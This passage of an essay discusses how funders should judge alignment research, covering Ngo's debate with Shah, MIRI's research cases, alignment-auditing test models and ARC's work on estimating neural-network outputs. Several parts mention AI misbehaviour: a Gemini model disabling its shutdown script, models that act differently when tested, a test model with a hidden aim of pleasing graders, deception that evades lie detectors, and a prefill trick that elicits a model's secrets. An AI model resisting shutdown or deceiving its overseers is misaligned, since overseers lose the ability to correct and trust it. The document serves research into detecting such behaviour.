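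Two weeks is also very short for some ideas. Someone who drops any idea that hasn't shown promise after two weeks can try 26 in a year, ignoring the extra time spent on promising ones, while someone who gives each idea six months can try two. Suppose all ideas are equally likely to be good, and every good one shows promise within six months. The first researcher will then find more good ideas if more than one in 13 good ideas shows promise within two weeks (26 × 1/13 = 2). The advice therefore looks sensible for experiments that take an afternoon. But patience can be better if slow ideas tend to be much more valuable, and for a question that allows no experiments, the share of good ideas that show promise within two weeks may be close to zero.

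The post acknowledges that the most important discoveries may come from undirected work that a strict time limit would stop. Team members disagree about how much this matters. They agree that part of the field should do such work, but think too many researchers already prefer it because it is enjoyable.

### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, objected to this way of reasoning in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. His argument has roughly four premises, the last of which he made clear only in later replies:

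1. For the most important breakthroughs, it was nearly impossible to name a path to impact in advance.
2. Open-ended curiosity often drove the people who made them.
3. Thinking about theories of change, comparative advantage and payoffs within ten years steers people away from such work.
4. Alignment needs more work of this kind, because approaches that lack a principled understanding rely on luck.

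Ngo called the first premise a provocative version of his claim, and supported it by arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. This is plausible but easy to overstate. Charles II founded the observatory at Greenwich in 1675 to help sailors find their longitude, twelve years before Newton published his theory of gravity. Newton could therefore have written that a better theory of the moon's motion would help navigators. He would still have missed nearly all of the theory's other uses, much as about half of the patents that result from a medical grant fall outside the grant's official purpose. Some breakthroughs also had an obvious use in advance. Bell Labs was looking for a replacement for the vacuum tube when its physicists invented the transistor.

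The larger problem is that Newton and Darwin were chosen as examples because they succeeded. Newton was just as curious about alchemy and spent decades on it, but nobody cites that as a reason to fund undirected work. Even if most breakthroughs had no foreseeable use, projects without one could still be a bad bet. Suppose 1,000 projects with no stated use lead to nine breakthroughs, and 100 projects with a stated use lead to one. Nine of the ten breakthroughs then came from projects with no stated use, but a project with a stated use was slightly more likely to succeed (1 percent against 0.9 percent).

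The selected cases do at least show that a funder who rejects every project without a path to impact will sometimes reject work as important as Darwin's. Such a loss may outweigh many ordinary successes.

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) supports the second premise, which is about motive, with the story of Galileo. He improved the telescope and showed the Venetian Senate that he could see ships long before they were visible to the naked eye, and the senators doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, where it had no such practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau wants interpretability researchers to use their own tools in the same way, on questions such as what it means to think.

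A reader of the essay objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he had long struggled with the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed, and rewrote a paragraph to say more about the debate over whether the earth goes round the sun. Another reader added that Galileo was curious about Jupiter because he could now expect a definite answer. So a patron would have done no harm by asking Galileo which dispute he hoped to settle, since he could have answered that even without knowing what use the moons of Jupiter would be. The telescope's use for spotting ships also helped, because it gave the Senate a reason to pay him.

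The evidence is more favourable to Ngo's third premise, which is a claim about cause and effect. The studies of biomedical funding suggest that the terms of a grant affect which risks scientists take. Lindsey's two projects suggest that naming a task too early can hurt even when a good task is found later. Both support delaying the demand for a path to impact more than they support never making it. Ngo also says that a ten-year limit would produce scarcity and tension. That may be true, but researchers who believe they have only a few years will probably feel both whatever funders ask.

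Ngo and his critics differ most on the fourth premise. He divides safety work into three types: work that helps mainly by persuading politicians and company leaders, engineering to make models more aligned, and science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He wants more of the third type, partly because if it works, people will know in advance that it has worked. He thinks complete reverse-engineering was an attempt at such science, and he fears that practical interpretability will become engineering at best and persuasion in practice. For example, he says research on models that behave differently when tested could help fix them, or could end up only supplying evidence to alarm people.

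### The replies

Rohin Shah, who leads work on safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, so someone who thinks they can succeed should lean toward them. He pointed out that most people would count much of this "engineering" as science. He also thinks several current methods, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, could prevent a catastrophe, though people might not know this in advance.

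This reply has the same weakness as the appeal to Newton. Most progress may come from small improvements because most people work on them, so a fair comparison would measure progress per year of effort. The reply also assumes that small improvements can solve the problem. That is true of making better glasses, but no series of better estimates would have found the value of infinity minus infinity. Shah did state this assumption openly, though, and it holds for a good deal of alignment work, including the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, which needed no theory of intelligence.

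Shah also complained that Ngo had not made clear how much his objection depended on this belief about engineering. Ngo answered that he doesn't think people must understand intelligence from first principles to keep everyone from dying, and he puts the chance of catastrophe below half. He claims that work has to aim at something principled before anyone can rely on it to do good. Shah would put at least a 10 percent chance on any given part of the field, including the scientific part, making things worse, but he still expects the field as a whole to reduce risk substantially. The question for a funder choosing between their views is whether partial understanding will be enough for the systems that matter.

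Another participant agreed that curiosity had driven much good work, but asked whether it had also "got humanity into its current mess". In this participant's view, curiosity was the main force behind AI progress until commercial motives took over a few years ago. Ngo replied that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thought, and that the pursuit of better scores through massive-scale deep learning had interrupted that effort. He admitted that such explanations are easy to construct afterwards. His reply also leaves the worry mostly unanswered, because the people who built the first neural networks were curious too, and their work led to the present systems whether or not it explained thought.

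### Why visible output may select for easy problems

John Wentworth has argued that the demand for results can distort a field even if every researcher is honest. Funders want results, which people working on easy problems can provide and people working on the hardest and most important problems usually can't. The people working on easy problems therefore get more money and train more students, and after some years they make up most of the field.

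Suppose 100 researchers work on easy problems and 100 on hard ones. In any year, 60 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second have a visible result, and a funder renews only those who do. Even if nobody changes topic or exaggerates anything, about 22 of the first group and one of the second remain after three annual reviews.

A demand for a path to impact can have the same effect, because a path is easiest to write for a problem that people already understand. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of Google DeepMind's approach, describes a similar problem in interpretability. Researchers put extra effort into looking inside a network, but others then compare their results with those of methods that skip this effort. The work that wins the comparison survives, and it may not be the work that produced understanding.

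In the discussion of the post, one reader replies that it makes sense to look for lost keys under the lamp first, because you will find them faster if they are there. Starting with the easier problems is reasonable for a while, but the reader doesn't say when to move on to the harder ones. Wentworth worries that a field funded by results will never move on to them.

A funder who stops asking for results still has to choose between people, and will choose by something else, which may be reputation, confidence, or agreement with the funder's own views. None of these obviously favours people who are making progress on hard problems. The history of sparse autoencoders also suggests that the kind of output matters more than the amount. Reductions in reconstruction error were visible, frequent and fairly easy to produce, as Wentworth would predict. The team corrected course because of a harder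 demand, that the tool do something people could not do as well without it.

This answer works only where someone can state the harder demand. For the question of what it means for a network to have a goal, evaluators may have to choose between a poor test and no test. In that case, Wentworth's argument is a good reason not to compare the applicants with people who work on easier problems.

### Understanding that speeds up AI

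Results in alignment theory can be used by people the researchers did not have in mind. The main practical effect of the μP rule for learning rates, for example, was to make large models easier to train. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives several more examples while defending the field against the charge that it has contributed little to progress in AI. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a method for seeing what an image classifier responds to and used it to design one of the best classifiers of the time. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, the components that continue repeated sequences, led to better state space models, a type of language model.

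These count as successes for the field, but they would worry anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast. It is hard to say how worried they should be. If the charge were true, the harm so far would be small, but the essay calls the charge unfair and says that one could make a very long list of such improvements. AI companies also have large staffs who can use a training improvement within weeks, while few people are waiting to use a better concept of a goal. So even if a theory of training is equally valuable for safety and for speeding up AI, it will probably be used to speed up AI first.

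A funder can't avoid this by supporting only alignment research if Ngo is right to doubt that anyone can clearly separate it from capabilities research. *Quotes*, an online collection of remarks on how safety work can backfire, expresses doubt that anyone can weigh such effects precisely enough to say whether a project does good on balance. That seems too pessimistic for, say, a method whose only known use is to make training cheaper, but it is fair for most theory.

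Practical safety work can also speed up the release of AI systems. Wei Dai, in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and governments can understand it, so that they are unlikely to release a system while it remains unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure or easy to overlook, so leaders may release a system in spite of them. Solving a legible problem can therefore remove the last reason for delay while illegible ones remain. Researchers can also write a convincing path to impact most easily for legible problems. The participant who blamed curiosity for the present situation cited illegible problems as a reason to be *more* strategic about research. But a funder who requires a path that any reviewer can follow will tend to support work on problems that companies would have noticed anyway.

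### What the answer depends on

If something achievable in the time left would help, a short deadline is a reason to ask for a path to impact, since a result that arrives after the dangerous decisions is useless. But someone who believes that only a new understanding will work should prefer a small chance of getting it in time to a certainty of finishing something inadequate. Google DeepMind's approach and Ngo's can therefore both be reasonable responses to a short deadline, given different views about how hard alignment is.

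Insisting on a task is safer when the task gives good feedback. Shah told Wiblin, the host of 80,000 Hours, that researchers can already practise on the main difficulties, including overseeing systems more capable than people. Wiblin doubted that success with present models is much evidence about such systems. The discussion of the post gives an example. Researchers can sometimes get a model to reveal a secret by forcing its answer to begin with words like "My secret plan is". A more capable model might recognise the trick, so a high success rate today could lead people to choose the wrong method. *balancing rigor and utility a review of a pragmatic vision*, which supports the change of approach, warns that a task drifts further from the real goal the harder people optimise for it. Google DeepMind's own example is a lie detector that catches only models that openly admit to lying. It would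 do very well on a test made of such admissions but fail on a model that deceives strategically. When the best available task is this poor, a funder who insists on it may do more harm than one who asks for no task.

Asking for a path to impact is also easier when the problem is well posed. When one of Google's Gemini models disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down, Nanda's team asked whether it was protecting itself or had misunderstood its instructions. They read the model's reasoning and found that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. After they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. A developer would have known what to do next given either answer, so the question already had a path to impact. The question "Does this model have goals?" has no such path, because people disagree about what would count as an answer.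 The post still includes it among its promising areas, which suggests that the team would not reject a project only because it lacked a path. In the discussion, a reader proposed that researchers may go without a proxy task if they can explain why one is hard to find and why the work is still worth continuing. The reply was that this seemed reasonable but set a high bar.

The smaller the next step, the less it makes sense to ask about its path to impact. Two weeks of exploration by one person may take less time than applicants and reviewers would spend on a theory of change, and will often be more informative. By the time researchers request five years of salaries for ten people, they should at least be able to say what they have ruled out, and a funder can reasonably ask who would use the result if the work succeeds.

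Only the risk of harmful use can justify asking about impact when the work is cheap and the problem is badly posed. The funder then needs to ask who else could use the result, and how soon. Theorists who can't say how their work would make AI safer can often say whether it would make training faster, because that effect is easier to test. If it would, they can decide before starting whether to publish, though keeping results private has drawbacks, as MIRI's closed projects showed.

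## What can be asked for in place of a full path to impact?

Theorists who cannot describe every step from their results to a safer AI system can often still say what kind of route they have in mind. MIRI's supporters and critics had not agreed on what its route was. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, collected the arguments for MIRI's search for a theory of ideal reasoning and found four different claims that people had often confused. The claims depend on different facts, so judging the work requires knowing which one the researchers are making.

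### Naming the route

The most modest claim is incidental utility, which means that people working on safety will gain something useful from the research, even if other research would give them more. Wei Dai, for example, argued that work on decision theory helps people understand how an AI system that makes decisions in a flawed way might fail. The main objection is that the work might do more to speed up AI than to make it safe, which Dai gave as a reason for giving up decision theory himself. Incidental utility alone gives a funder little reason to prefer the project to many others.

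The argument for deconfusion research is that there is little hope of aligning advanced AI while people remain so confused about minds and agency. Supporters compare trying to do so to planning a trip to the moon before anyone has invented calculus. They don't promise a finished theory, but their argument depends on clearer concepts changing what developers do, and on MIRI's research being the best way to get those concepts. Rohin Shah doubted that an inexact theory could support all the further steps to a working system. Ngo pointed out that other safety research also makes people less confused. The work on reward-seeking gives his point some support, since researchers arrived at a better definition of reward-seeking while working out how to measure it in trained models.

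Precise specification is the hope that the theory will become exact enough for people to design an advanced AI system from the ground up and know how it reasons. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build at least two further levels on it, as economists tried to get from individual preferences to markets and from markets to inflation and recessions. The hope depends on such a theory existing, developers being able to afford to use it, and it arriving before someone builds advanced AI another way. Paul Christiano expected good reasoning to be too messy for an elegant theory. The timing condition already looks doubtful, because nobody designed today's leading systems from a theory of reasoning.

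The prediction case avoids that problem but requires much more. The theory has to let people roughly predict what any AI system will do, including one that nobody designed by hand. Rice and Manheim compare this to the difference between "there exists" and "for all" in logic. A designer needs one system that the theory describes, while a forecaster needs the theory to work for whatever system developers build. A single important kind of system whose behavior the theory can't predict would therefore count against this case. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for the prediction case, though some critics seemed to assume that MIRI had. John Wentworth does argue for it.

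What counts as a failure depends on which case is made for the work. Logical induction predicts nothing about a particular trained network, which would be a serious objection if the case for it were prediction, but matters little if the case is deconfusion.

Rice and Manheim also combine the claims into one logical formula. MIRI's agenda is promising if AI safety matters, if research on machine learning is unlikely to solve the problem, and if at least one of the deconfusion, specification and prediction cases holds. Because only one of the three has to hold, researchers defending the agenda can switch to another whenever a critic refutes one, unless they said at the start which case they were relying on.

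For specification, the formula requires both that a precise theory exists and that people can use it to align AI. For prediction, however, it omits the second requirement, even though people could know that a system will do harm without knowing how to build one that won't. The condition about machine learning is also stricter than most funders need. Someone with money for ten projects can reasonably support one as a backup, even if the other nine look promising.

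### A problem that only the new idea solves

Naming a route does not show that the researchers have learned anything. In the discussion of *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), Marks suggests testing for this by asking people who claim an insight to show that they can solve a problem nobody else can. His example is the physicists who proved in 1945 that they understood the atom by producing a far larger explosion per gram of material than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

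Researchers can be asked for a test problem that people with the insight can solve and people without it can't. The problem can be quite artificial, and the researchers can even choose it after they have had the idea. This is different from a proxy task, where success has to bring researchers closer to safe AI.

Dufay could have met this demand. Suppose he had given ten pairs of strongly electrified bodies to a rival who believed in only one kind of electricity, and had asked him to say which pairs would attract without bringing the two bodies in any pair together. The rival would have had to guess, and would have got all ten right about once in a thousand tries. Dufay could have used his silk thread to sort the bodies by their kind of electricity and so predict which pairs would attract.

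But nobody could have set that problem before Dufay's discovery. A patron who wanted to measure progress in 1732 would more likely have counted the materials that each experimenter added to the list of electrics. Dufay would easily have had the highest count, but his result also made the list pointless, and he would have received no credit for discovering two kinds of electricity. Marks accepts that a change of concepts may make a problem fixed in advance obsolete. He still prefers to fix one where possible, because it can guide the research as well as check it.

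Marks's own proposal concerns alignment auditing, in which an investigator looks for hidden faults in a model. A team at Anthropic built AI agents that do this and measured how often they found a known fault when given different tools. Tools for reading the model's internal activity and for searching its training data seemed to help most. Marks wants researchers who build such tools to aim to raise the agents' success rate on a standard set of test models. Someone who studies how two models differ, for example, would have to help an agent discover that one of them had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code.

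Ngo replied that the bigger a scientific advance is, the harder it is to predict which problems it will solve, an argument like the one he later made about Newton and Darwin. He also thought a bad measure was worse than none, because it misleads people. Marks agreed about bad measures, but said that Ngo had not shown this one to be bad. Ngo's argument is a good reason not to choose the problem before anyone has the idea, but a much weaker objection to asking which problem it solves once they do. He himself says that scientists should be able to make powerful new predictions.

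Researchers who choose the problem afterwards can design it around their method. Others may have failed to solve it only because they never tried. The result is stronger evidence for the method if a rival gets the same problem, the same computing budget and a reason to win.

Good test problems also take a lot of work to build. Anthropic's most elaborate test model had a hidden aim of doing whatever it believed graders would rate highly. Marks estimates that building it took one person 8 to 12 months of full-time work, though he thinks he could now make a similar one in 1.5 to 3 months. The original model's training data included documents that more or less stated the secret, so an agent that found one of them had most of the answer. A researcher who knows the secret can also give it away by accident when writing the agent's instructions, because the hard part of auditing is usually thinking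 of the right hypothesis.

Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, worries that current models are poor at keeping secrets, so simply questioning them works well. He doesn't expect questioning to work on the systems that concern him most. Fabien Roger suggests looking for test models on which every existing method scores close to 0 percent and the new one close to 100. That standard suits exploratory theory better than a gradual rise in the average score, because careful tuning might raise a success rate from 50 to 60 percent but is less likely to turn complete failure into success.

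### A milestone inside the theory

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano now leads, has set a standard drawn from its own theory. ARC wants explanations of why neural networks behave as they do. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states how good such an explanation should be and calls this standard the Matching Sampling Principle.

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on N random inputs and take the mean. The expected squared error is V/N, where V is the variance of the output. According to the principle, for every type of network, some method does at least as well with about the same amount of computation when given a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation can be about as long as the list of the network's weights, and only a program has to be able to read it. The method must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it works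 from the network's structure and never assumes that untried inputs behave like the ones it has tried.

Suppose a network takes 20 binary digits, which allows about a million inputs. A crude look at its structure suggests an average output of 0, but it outputs 1 on each of the first 100 inputs tested. Sampling would therefore give an estimate close to 1. A mechanistic method can count those 100 inputs but still uses 0 for the rest, so its estimate is about 0.0001. If the network always outputs 1, the method will estimate the average correctly only if its explanation of the network shows why.

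ARC's first version of the principle had a loophole, because the "explanation" could contain only the average. ARC closed it by dividing the input into two parts, c and x, and requiring the method to estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c. If c has 100 binary digits, it has about 10³⁰ possible values, too many for an explanation to include the average for each.

A stricter version requires that people can find the explanation with about as much computation as training took. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from running it. Sampling would still work on a network scrambled this way, but analyzing its finished weights would reveal nothing more. ARC therefore plans to build the explanation during training, as each piece of structure forms.

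ARC thinks this matters for safety because the worst behaviour may be too rare to appear in any test. Suppose an AI system causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. If we can tell from the system's structure that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, but seeing a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸. Developers could then train the system so that the estimated chance falls, even if nobody had ever seen it fail.

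In Rice and Manheim's terms, this is close to the prediction case, and the path to impact still has gaps. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that ARC has spent little time on realistic inputs, such as what people type into a chatbot, or on what should count as a good outcome. A reader of Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) objected that no analysis of a model can settle what counts as a good outcome, because whether an action fits someone's intentions depends on the person and the situation. Christiano would ask how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. He thinks an answer would get them most, but not all, of what they want.

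#### Random networks

The simplest case shows how calculation can be more accurate than sampling. A unit computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ and replaces negative results with zero, where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables. The sum is normal with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the unit's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Averaging the unit's output over 100 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.3.

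Later layers are harder, because the numbers that reach them are no longer exactly normal or independent. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates the averages and covariances at each layer from those at the layer before. For more accuracy, it also tracks higher-order quantities, which measure how far the values depart from a normal distribution.

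They studied networks with random weights and proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof covers units whose response is a polynomial. They also tested networks with units like the one above, 256 to a layer. With four hidden layers, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did. It did especially well on rare events. With the computation needed for 5,695 samples, its typical error was below 30 percent for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. That many samples would usually include no such event.

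The advantage shrinks as networks get deeper. It was about a thousandfold with two hidden layers, but with eight, the most elaborate version of the method did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width and K is the highest order they track. At a width of 256, raising K by one takes about 256 times as much computation. Sampling would use that extra computation to cut its squared error by a factor of 256. If the conjectured limit is a fair guide, and ignoring constants, their method would cut its own squared error by a factor of 64 with four layers and 8 with 32 layers.

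#### Trained networks

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* studies networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. It compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step is to update the explanation as training changes the weights.

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* shows how far away that is. It describes tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. ARC fully explained a network with 10 weights and calculated its error rate as about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. It more or less understands one with 32 weights. The next one it studied closely has 432 weights and picks the right number from a list of ten 95.3 percent of the time. ARC worked out what several of its units do, including one that tracks the largest number so far. It used these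 findings to build by hand a larger network that is right 99 percent of the time.

ARC counted that as incomplete, although many researchers would have published it as an explanation, because nobody could use it to estimate the trained network's accuracy as well as sampling does. ARC then offered the problem as a public challenge. Having the milestone let ARC see a gap that an impressive demonstration would have hidden.

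#### A public contest

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd invited anyone to improve on ARC's methods for random networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* allowed sampling but predicted that the best possible methods would avoid it. The networks first had eight layers, and AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) raised this to 32. In *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, a contestant in that phase reports that their analytic method scored worse than plain sampling and that an improved form of sampling scored 23 times better than the analytic method.

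This result counts against the current methods for deep networks, but it does not refute the principle that a good mechanistic method exists, because a failed search can't show that there isn't one. ARC also has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so a defender could always dispute a supposed counterexample. To refute the principle strictly, someone would have to define the term and then prove that, for some type of network, no explanation of the allowed length lets a mechanistic method match sampling.

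The research programme is easier to refute. Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but sees less than a 50 percent chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. If it is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, and he is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives one ARC researcher's personal views and not the organisation's, admits that the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate. It says continued failure would be "a huge red flag". A funder could set a definite test by naming a date by which the method must match sampling on the network with 432 weights. The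 method should also have to work on copies from other training runs, since one estimate might be right by luck.

### What the three demands cost and reveal

| Demand | Cost to the researcher | How to game it | What a failure tells the funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named route | A few days of thought and writing | Choose the vaguest route, or change routes after a setback | Which premise was false, if someone checks the premises |
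| A test problem | Weeks, or most of a year if someone has to build a test model | Design the problem around the method, or tune the method to the test | The insight may be empty, or it may solve some other problem |
| An internal milestone | Often years, because it directs the main research | Set an easy milestone, or exploit an undefined term | The theory cannot yet do what its authors said it should |

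Naming a route to impact takes so little effort that funders can ask it of nearly any researcher, but researchers can do it without discovering anything. The named route becomes useful later, when a premise fails, because it lets the funder see whether the case for the project has failed too. For example, if developers never build AI from a theory of reasoning, that defeats the specification case but not the deconfusion case.

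Test problems are harder to fake when outsiders can compete, but high-scoring methods may go unexplained. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, one contestant in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest looked at 1,405 graded entries and found 864 that scored better than the contestant's own, almost none of them with a public explanation. People could see from the score that a method worked, but not why. ARC had offered a separate prize for the method that most improved understanding. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* stated that ARC was less interested in finely tuned constants and opaque code, and left the choice to ARC's discretion, so someone still had to judge the ideas even though the contest had an exact score.

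An internal milestone can improve the research as well as measure it. ARC introduced the basic form of its method in 2022, but found two essential corrections only after it made beating sampling its goal. Without them, the method's error does not shrink as networks get wider. However, researchers may spend years pursuing a milestone that turns out to have little to do with safety. ARC's milestone is less likely than most to be undermined by changing concepts, because a network's average output stays well defined whatever people come to think about goals or agency. But if ARC misses it, a funder will learn little about whether some other theory of neural networks would have worked.
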